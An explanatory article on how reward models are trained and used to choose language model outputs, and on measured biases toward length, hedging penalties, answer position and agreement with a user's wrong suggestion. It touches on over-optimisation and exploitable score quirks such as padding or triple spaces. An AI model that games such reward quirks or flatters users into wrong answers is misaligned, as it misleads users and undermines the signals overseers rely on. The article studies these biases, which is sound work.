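# Reward model bias and its effect on choosing among language model outputs

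## How reward models are trained and used to choose outputs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to track how good the answer is. Developers need such scores because a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by random sampling, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer one time and a muddled one the next. People can pick the better answer a few thousand times, but a training run requires far more picks, so developers use the reward model instead. Its score, called the proxy reward, stands in for true quality, which may mean correctness or considered human judgement depending on the task. However, the score also responds to features such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for those features too.

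### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to collect it. A language model already fine-tuned on good examples writes two answers to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. A language model can also do the labelling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two public collections, one consisting of 270,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had judged.

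To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, a gap of 3 about 95%.

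The formula assumes that one score per answer explains all the comparisons. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, and raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of raters who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the raters like brief answers and half like long ones, the fitted score blends the two preferences and may match neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly presents the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

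That loss, for one record, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the formula still gives to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect on training. This is logistic regression on score differences, and the loss does not account for why the labeller chose as they did.

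A reward model is usually a language model with an extra linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number.

### Scores compare answers to the same prompt

Only differences enter the formula. Add 6 to the score of every answer to one particular prompt, and each predicted preference stays where it was, as does the loss. Rafailov and colleagues state the point as an equivalence: two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ belong to the same class if

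$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone, and all members of a class imply the same preference probabilities. No quantity of comparisons can separate them.

If a reward model scores two limericks 4 and 3, and two solutions to an algebra problem −2 and −3, it predicts the same 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The scores don't show whether the weaker limerick is better than the stronger solution, so a developer who discarded every answer below zero would lose both solutions for no good reason. Comparing two policies by their average score is safe if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset, the constant added to all its scores, cancels. Offsets can distort comparisons of averages over different prompts and correlations that pool scores from many prompts. Some developers shift the scores to average zero on every prompt,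 but this fixes the offset only by convention, as if a typical limerick and a typical algebra solution were equally good.

It is less clear how much the offset matters in practice. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, drew 32 answers per prompt from each of five open models, on 4,000 prompts, and tried to predict each model's average score from the prompt alone. A linear predictor worked surprisingly well. With one of the three reward models they tried, it explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on new prompts, depending on the answering model, though only 19% to 34% among mathematics prompts. They tentatively suggest that preference datasets may push the reward model towards one common scale because they hold many prompts with few answers each. However, predictable scores may still not be comparable across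 prompts, because the offset could vary smoothly with the topic and a linear predictor would pick that up just as well.

### Best-of-n sampling, RLHF and routing

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use. A system draws $n$ answers to a prompt from the policy, which is the language model whose answers the reward model scores, and returns the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y_i).$$

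Choosing the highest-scoring candidate doesn't change the policy's parameters. Because all the candidates answer the same prompt, a constant offset added to their scores doesn't affect the choice. The size of the lead doesn't matter either, so an answer is chosen whether it is ahead by 0.01 or by 5. Developers also use this procedure to build training sets, keeping the top-scoring answers and fine-tuning on them, which is called rejection sampling.

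Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy, so that high-scoring answers become likelier on the first draw. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers. The other term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.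 Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, calls the penalty the main practical tool against over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The formula divides an answer's reward by $\beta$, takes the exponential, and multiplies the result by the probability that the reference policy gives the answer. It then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same offset to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor.

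Because the formula is exponential, a small difference in score can move the optimal policy a long way when $\beta$ is small. Take two answers that the reference policy produces equally often, with scores 1 apart. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the better-scoring one by $e$ to 1, or 73% of the time, the same share that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Malik and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in most of their reinforcement learning runs. At that value, a score lead of just 0.69 makes an answer as likely as a rival that the reference policy produces a million times more often, although a lead of that size means raters prefer the answer only two times in three. Real training runs normally stop well short of the optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which they move.

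Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any Bradley-Terry comparison. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The trained policy contains an implicit reward model, whose rewards anyone can calculate from the ratio of probabilities.

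Routing means deciding which of several language models should answer a prompt. The router has to estimate each model's expected score on that prompt, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$ for model $i$, before any answer exists. Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted one predictor per model and sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for computation, set in proportion to the model's size. The offset still doesn't affect the choice, because all the candidates face the same prompt, but the scale matters once the penalty is included, because the router is weighing reward against computation. Their router beat a rule that picks the model with the best average score for each category of prompt. They measured success by reward-model score, however, so whether the chosen models' answers are better depends on the reward model. Routing also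 requires the reward model to compare answers from different models, whereas it usually ranks several samples from one.

### What the benchmarks test

Most benchmarks for reward models consist of prompts with answers that have already been ranked. In the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench*, the first widely used one, each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and the reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The items cover chat, safety and reasoning, and the *RewardBench* paper describes many of the rejected answers as having subtle but checkable faults, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

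RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model scores one right answer above three wrong ones. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a model with an independent 90% chance of scoring the right answer above each wrong one would succeed only 73% of the time. Malik and colleagues took most of the 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so that the prompts were less likely to have appeared in reward models' training data. Five of the six domains use the four-answer format, covering factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, like naming a colour of the rainbow. It rewards a model for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the score differences among correct answers smaller than the gap between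 correct and incorrect ones. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. A high score partly predicts how useful a reward model is in practice, and does so better for best-of-n sampling than for RLHF.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a plain Bradley-Terry scorer with 8 billion parameters, tops the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, with an average of 84.1%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the benchmark's builders prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini did better in mathematics, scoring 89.8% to the Skywork model's 77.6%. The judges in the ranking date from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the scorer would compare with the language models of late 2026.

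There is also reason to discount part of the Skywork family's lead on older benchmarks. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) took 154 items from the JudgeBench benchmark whose prompts end with an unusual instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, and deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which doesn't change whether each answer is correct. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points for the family's flagship, trained on 40 million pairs, and by 4.6 points for the Skywork model that tops RewardBench 2. Wang reads this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, possibly through leaked test data. Outsiders can't check for a leak because Skywork has not released its training set.

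### Generative judges

Generative reward models, also called generative judges, have begun to replace scalar reward models for some uses. They give their verdicts as text. In the pairwise form that *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines, the model takes a prompt and two answers, generates a critique or a check of the solution, and then names the better answer. Developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning on whether its verdict matches the label, so it also depends on preference data. It takes far more compute to run than a scalar model. Finding the best of 16 answers by pairwise knockout takes 15 judgments, and judgments in one version of Su and colleagues' system averaged 4,395 tokens (word fragments). A scalar model needs 16 short passes and generates no text.

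The clearest case of scalar reward models being replaced is in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks whose answers are hard to verify, it replaced them with a generative judge guided by written rubrics. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judgments together. For easily checked tasks, simple rules or test cases can supply the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) proposes a single language-model judge for both kinds of task, and reports better results when that judge is trained on the policy's own answers. One company's switch and one research proposal do not establish a general shift, and scalar models still need little compute, which is a strong reason to use them for best-of-n sampling.

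Whether a judge or a scorer is more accurate depends heavily on which models are compared. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 averages 86.4% as a judge across a set of reward benchmarks, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer averages 76.5%. But the judge has 671 billion parameters, and the scorer is an older version than the one that leads RewardBench 2.

More reasoning in the judge does not reliably produce a better policy either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared generative judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, using both to train policies for creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from a larger judge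 trained on readers' votes. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

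## What counts as a bias in a reward model

A reward model is biased when its score systematically changes with a feature that doesn't affect an output's true quality, or changes out of proportion to the feature's effect on quality. Ordinary mistakes, which favour no particular feature, don't count as bias. What counts also depends on how true quality is defined, so a tendency that is a bias when quality means correctness may accurately reflect the preferences of the people who labelled the training data.

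### Quality, features and noise

For a chosen feature $\phi$ of an answer, such as its length in words, write the score as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\big(x,\phi(x,y)\big) + \varepsilon(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $b$ is the feature term, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the score. Comparisons fix scores only up to an offset for each prompt, so the useful form is the difference between two answers to the same prompt:

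$$\Delta r = \Delta q + \Delta b + \Delta\varepsilon.$$

The middle term, $\Delta b$, is the artefact: the part of the score difference that comes from bias.

Calling a score difference disproportionate requires a unit of quality. If true quality means the considered judgement of some group of people, the Bradley-Terry formula supplies one by converting the share who prefer an answer into a score difference. Suppose that 62% of careful readers prefer an explanation with a worked example to the same explanation without one, which makes $\Delta q$ about 0.5. If the reward model scores the versions with an example 2 points higher on average, about 1.5 of those points are bias, even though the model has the direction right. Correctness doesn't supply a unit, because the rules of arithmetic don't determine how many points higher a right answer should score than a wrong one. A standard based on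 correctness therefore mostly constrains the order of the scores.

The noise term is the part of the score unrelated to quality or to the chosen feature. It varies between texts, but a scalar reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise but not the bias. If a feature adds 0.4 points on average and the noise in each pair's difference has a standard deviation of 2, a single pair provides almost no evidence of the effect, but averaging over 400 independent pairs reduces the standard error to 0.1.

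Whether a reward model's errors look like noise depends on which features someone has thought to examine. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose features that might raise scores and then refine the promising ones. A typo in one sampled answer led the search to spelling errors, then to doubled words, and eventually to triple spaces between words. Few people would have thought to test for triple spaces, but on questions about politics they raised the scores from the Skywork model that tops RewardBench 2.

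*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same decomposition, but its feature term is identical for every prompt. This is a strong restriction, because a feature's effect on the reward can depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model adds about 2.3 points for list formatting in how-to guides and almost nothing across a broad mixture of prompts. Some of those 2.3 points may reflect better quality, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide.

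### Annotators' preferences and differences in values

Annotators may unconsciously associate long answers with good ones, which according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) leads to "disproportionate rewards for verbosity". A reward model that reproduces this habit exactly makes no error as a prediction of what annotators choose. It is still biased as a measure of correctness. To separate the two, let $h$ be the score that would match the annotators' choices perfectly:

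$$r - q = (r - h) + (h - q).$$

A reward model's scores can differ from its annotators' judgments, and those judgments can differ from true quality. More labels from the same annotators can reduce the first difference but not the second.

A developer could eliminate the second bracket by defining true quality as whatever annotators choose. That definition is hard to accept when annotators make choices they would take back. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people notice fewer factual errors in more assertive text. A rater who picks a confident answer without noticing its error hasn't expressed a preference for errors.

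Some disagreements about which answer is better remain even after careful thought. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open-weight reward models and found significant differences along several dimensions of human value. One contrasts agency, roughly personal achievement and independence, with communion, or closeness to other people. If someone asks whether to move away for a job, two thoughtful readers could rank the same pair of answers differently on those grounds, and neither would be mistaken. A reward model whose ranking matches one reader's is biased only relative to a stated target. The source of the value also matters. If a developer meant the reward model to follow the annotators, but it instead kept a leaning from its pretrained base model, that leaning is a bias whether or not anyone objects to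 the value itself.

Annotators in different datasets also have different preferences, so a single score cannot be faithful to all of them. Lamparth and colleagues report that Findeis and colleagues tested the principle that neutral answers are better than informative ones. Where the principle applied, it matched 58.0% of human labels in the PRISM dataset but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

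### Spurious and partly informative features

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about true quality once the prompt and the answer's other listed features are known. For example, length is spurious if average quality is the same at every length among answers to one prompt that match in tone, formatting and number of necessary steps. If average quality varies with length among those answers, they call length structurally relevant.

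Whether a feature counts as a bias depends on which features are on the list. Without the number of necessary steps on it, length becomes relevant, because longer answers tend to contain more of the steps. It also depends on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers being examined. Length might be spurious among solutions to school algebra problems but relevant among travel itineraries. The definition also assumes that answers can differ in only one feature. Lamparth and colleagues concede that this assumption is fragile in ordinary language, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

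Usually, only part of the connection between an answer's length and its quality is real. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) separated the real part from the rest by experiment, using GPT-4 as the judge. The paper splits quality into desirability, which covers matters like correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times over, which is longer but carries no more information, won less than half the time, so the judge was not responding to length alone. The paper measures information by conditional entropy, which rises when text is harder to predict from the instruction. An invented detail can raise it just as a useful one can, so the experiment is better evidence of what the judge responds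 to than of how much length is worth.

The two-way split between relevant and irrelevant features handles features like length badly. Part of length's connection with quality is real, so the definition classes length as relevant even when the extra text is padding. Lamparth and colleagues accept this as a conservative choice and describe the split as a summary of a continuum.

Treating length as unrelated to quality causes the opposite error. Huang and colleagues assume that true quality differences average zero whatever the lengths of the two answers. Suppose instead that every extra 100 words comes with 0.3 points of real quality and 0.5 points of score. The bias is then 0.2 points per 100 words, but a method that subtracts the average score at each length removes the full 0.5. Bu and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found this kind of problem when two ways of reducing a reward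 model's reliance on length more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead use "artifact" for features of an answer that don't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold type, and contrast these with a quality signal that does. This definition misclassifies some important cases. Sycophancy would not count as an artifact, because nobody can tell whether an answer agrees with the user without reading the prompt, while good grammar would, even though it improves nearly any answer.

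Their proof that ordinary preference training cannot always separate quality from artefacts is more convincing. If length and quality always rise together in the training pairs, a model that scores quality, a model that scores length and any blend of the two fit the data equally well. The models' rankings differ only for answers where length and quality don't rise together, such as padded ones.

### Four cases

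Suppose someone asks how to change a car tyre. One answer omits the step of loosening the wheel nuts before jacking up the car, and another includes it and is 30 words longer. The longer answer is better, so a reward model should score it higher. The model is biased toward length only if the difference in scores is larger than the added step justifies. Showing this requires many pairs of answers and a unit for measuring quality.

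If the extra 30 words only repeat earlier instructions, quality stays the same or drops slightly because there is more to read, so any systematic rise in the score is an artefact. Hu and colleagues tried a crude version of this case with pasted answers. Padding that repeats the content in new words would be a harder test.

It is less clear whether a reward model is biased when it penalizes a correct answer for opening with "I'm not entirely sure". If true quality means correctness alone, the hedge doesn't affect it, and any systematic penalty is a bias. If true quality means usefulness to the reader, a small penalty is legitimate when the fact is settled, because the hedge may lead the reader to check it needlessly. When the evidence is thin, the hedge is useful information, and a flat assertion that happens to be right may be the worse answer.

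Suppose a user writes that 7 × 8 is 56 and the answer agrees. The answer deserves a high score because it is correct, but the score doesn't show whether the reward model responds to correctness or to agreement. Testing the model with a user who proposes 54 can distinguish the two, because the correct answer then disagrees with the user. Once correctness is included as a feature, agreement is spurious here. But if nobody knows the right answer, agreement with a well-informed user can be reasonable evidence that an answer is correct.

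### Holding correctness fixed

For questions with checkable answers, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which holds correctness fixed and tests whether another feature changes the score. It explicitly does not require "global length neutrality". Its length test uses school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution, a concise correct solution (171 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words on average). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. A gap in either direction counts as a bias, including one caused by penalizing wordiness.

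This is arguably too strict about small differences. A reader might reasonably mark down a school problem's solution for 300 words of padding, and a reward model that did the same would sometimes get a close comparison wrong. A penalty large enough to regularly rank wrong answers above right ones is much harder to defend.

For hedging, Fein and colleagues require an ordering. Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty:

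$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

A reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a correct but hedged one, then a wrong but hedged one, and a wrong and confident one last. Suppose it changes the score by a fixed amount $d$ whenever an answer hedges. The first inequality requires $d \le 0$ and the last requires $d \ge 0$, so $d$ must be zero. Any flat penalty or bonus for hedging, however small, breaks the ordering. A hedge may lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, but this requires a reward model that can distinguish the two, so Fein and colleagues set the standard for models with some capability on the task. Large penalties do the most damage. If a right answer leads a wrong one by 1 point and hedging lowers the score by 1.5, the confident wrong answer beats the hedged right one by half a point.

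By Fein and colleagues' standard, a reward model should always favour the user's suggestion when the suggestion is right and never when it is wrong. Deferring to the user can be sensible for a model that doesn't know the answer, so they keep only the questions on which the model ranks the correct answer first without any suggestion. They therefore measure only agreement that overrides a judgement the model could already make.

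### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no correct answer to check against, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests leave such requests out. A sceptic could argue that an essay or a piece of advice has no neutral standard by which to call a score biased. Even experts don't always share one. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric. Single-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews traced the disagreement to incompatible clinical frameworks rather than noise, so a reward model that matched one psychiatrist's judgments would look biased to another.

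People who disagree about the best answer can still agree on whether a particular change improves it. Probably no clinical framework favours triple spaces or an invented quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues define bias through such comparisons, which require neither a unit of quality nor an answer key. They have language models rewrite an answer so that it differs, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. The feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score while an outside judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the versions without it more often than not.

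The test misses some biases. Ending a reply about Python code with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score, but the judge's preference against the phrase was not statistically significant, so the test did not count the phrase as a bias. If the phrase adds nothing, the higher score is still an artefact. The test also misses features that the judge slightly favours and the reward model scores far too highly, and it can't detect a bias that the judge shares.

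Some of its positive results are also debatable. When users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model favoured answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, and the judge disfavoured them. Calling that a bias means taking a view on what good advice is. Wang and colleagues also removed by hand any candidate features that did not seem undesirable to people, which required a similar judgement.

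Lamparth and colleagues observe that anyone who tries to remove a feature's influence on the score has already judged that feature to be spurious. For open-ended answers, that is a value judgement, and a developer can make it explicit by stating whose judgement counts, on which prompts, and which features should not affect the score. Developers who decide differently can still agree on how much adding a bulleted list changes the score, and disagree only about whether it should.

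## Biases measured in current reward models

Length, hedging, answer order and agreement with the user affect the scores that current reward models give. The size of these effects varies widely between reward models, and the direction also varies for length and answer order. Fein and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running the same tests on five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training pipeline, but start from different language models, namely the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The Llama-based model is the leader on RewardBench 2. The fourth reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on the older DeBERTa architecture. It scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely better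 than guessing, so its results are mainly useful as a baseline from an earlier generation.

True quality in these tests means correctness, since every question has a known answer. The questions come from four public sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

### Length

For the length test on school mathematics, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times. They took the wrong solutions and the concise correct ones from these attempts, then had the same model write the verbose versions. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, about as long as the concise correct ones. The table shows the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

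| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, but chose the correct one 84% of the time when it was much longer. It would presumably also choose long wrong solutions over short correct ones. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was much longer. The Ai2 model, for example, chose the short wrong solution in 44% of cases, up from 19% when the lengths were similar. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.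 Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the small model that wrote the verbose solutions added mistakes or muddled steps, which deserve a lower score.

All three Skywork models penalised padded mathematics solutions but slightly favoured longer answers to general requests. Fein and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They then calculated the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It was +0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model, +0.07 and +0.09 for the two Qwen-based ones, +0.17 for DeBERTa and −0.06 for the Ai2 model. The positive correlations may partly reflect quality, because longer answers can contain useful detail as well as padding. Among mathematics solutions that weren't deliberately padded, the four newer models' correlations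 were all between −0.02 and +0.03.

On the same AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between length and score across the five models rises from 0.10 within prompts to 0.32 when answers to different prompts are pooled. Prompts that call for long answers may also happen to receive high scores, so the pooled figure overstates the effect of length on best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt.

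A second benchmark tests open-ended answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. They used a language model to shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, and kept only the pairs on which a stronger model still agreed with the human ranking. Among the seven reward models they tested, the share of previously correct choices that became wrong ranged from 12.5% for the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters to 38.2% for the Ai2 model. The Ai2 model had penalised long mathematics solutions more than any other in Fein and colleagues' test, but here it switched to the lengthened, worse answer most often. Whether a reward model favours long or short answers can therefore depend on the kind of text.

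Some of these reversals are noise from the rewriting. Across the nine features that Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested on scalar models, the Llama-based Skywork model went from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The evidence of a systematic effect is clearer for weaker models. The benchmark also shows differences between models with similar ordinary accuracy. The Ai2 model and the Llama-based Skywork model both ranked about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but 23.3% of the Ai2 model's correct choices reversed after the edits, compared with 11.4% of the Skywork model's.

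### Hedging

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by opening an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer had this phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across five reward models. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for the Ai2 model, 23.1 and 30.6 for the larger and smaller Qwen-based Skywork models, and 27.1 for the Llama-based one. DeBERTa had the smallest drop, but it was right only about half the time even without the hedge. Averaged over the four question sets, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the correct answer about 73% of the time when neither answer was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced that to 46%, so the model chose the wrong answer more often than the correct one.

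The effect was strongest in mathematics, where the same model chose the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time. It scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version in essentially every case, even when it had ranked a wrong answer first, so the penalty there looks automatic. The Ai2 model was more discriminating on PlausibleQA, where it scored the plain version of the correct answer higher 85% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, but only 24% of the time when it had ranked a wrong answer first. It also scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one 63% of the time, which is the order that Fein and colleagues' standard requires. On the other three question sets, it mostly penalised the hedge regardless.

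These answers are one sentence long, so the hedge is a large part of the text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues edited longer answers to make the worse one sound more certain and the better one less certain. This reversed 6.3% of the Llama-based Skywork model's correct choices and 20.7% of the Ai2 model's. The highest figure among the seven models was 28.1%.

The way an answer expresses doubt also affects its score. Fein and colleagues appended the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest tracked the model's own accuracy on the question. The Llama-based Skywork model did best, with a rank correlation of 0.35, although it had heavily penalized the hedge "I'm not entirely sure". DeBERTa's correlation was zero. *RewardExplainer* (2026), an automated search for biases, lists quantified uncertainty among the features that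 another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, may reward too highly. A penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" is therefore weak evidence of how a model will score "about 70% likely".

### Answer order

A scalar reward model's scores can depend on the order in which the user's prompt lists options. Because the model scores one answer at a time, it can't favour whichever answer comes first, as a language model judging two answers side by side can. Fein and colleagues placed the correct option in slots A, B, C and D, and recorded how often the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score.

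The measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four slots. A model that was right 90% of the time for slot A, 70% for B and C, and 50% for D would have a standard deviation of around 15 points. The measured values range from 0.8 points, for the Llama-based Skywork model on MMLU, to 27.7, for DeBERTa on school mathematics. The Skywork model's figure rose to 7.6 on school mathematics, so testing it only on MMLU would have missed most of its bias.

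DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first over the last. This position bias appeared even when the options stood in an ordinary sentence without letters. On school mathematics, accuracy differed between the first and last positions by 37.2 points for DeBERTa and 24.3 for the Llama-based Skywork model, which had no measurable gap on BigBench. Few requests to a chatbot list four candidate answers, so this bias probably matters less in practice than length or hedging, but it could affect a user who asks which of several products to buy.

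### Agreement with the user

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. On questions that the reward model had ranked correctly by itself, a wrong suggestion made it switch to the user's answer at these rates:

- 23.7% for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model
- 30.8% for the Llama-based Skywork model
- 43.1% for the smaller Qwen-based Skywork model
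- 58.3% for the Ai2 model
- 63.3% for DeBERTa.

When the user suggested the correct answer, the Ai2 model ranked that answer higher 99.6% of the time. DeBERTa did so only 60.2% of the time, slightly less often than it favored wrong suggestions, even though it had ranked all of these questions correctly before the hint was added. Some of its apparent sycophancy is therefore probably instability, where any added sentence can change the ranking of answers with close scores. Repeating the test with an irrelevant sentence would show how much of it is instability. The same concern applies less strongly to the newer models, which kept between 84% and nearly 100% of their correct rankings when the hint was right.

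The rates again depend on the subject. With the Llama-based Skywork model, a wrong suggestion succeeded on 51.0% of mathematics questions but only 11.7% of PlausibleQA questions. With the Ai2 model, the rates were 75.6% and 26.5%.

Deference also has a benefit that the main figures don't show. On mathematics questions that the reward model got wrong without a suggestion, a correct suggestion led the Ai2 model to choose the right answer 96.3% of the time and the Llama-based Skywork model 50.2% of the time. A developer whose users are usually right might get more accurate choices from the more deferential model, but the less deferential one would better serve users who ask because they are unsure or mistaken.

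### Comparison with human preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with human preferences rather than with correct answers. A language model wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset chose the more flattering or agreeable answer about as often as the human majority did, though in many cases on different pairs. These pairs mostly concern opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so they do not test whether a model will endorse a false answer.

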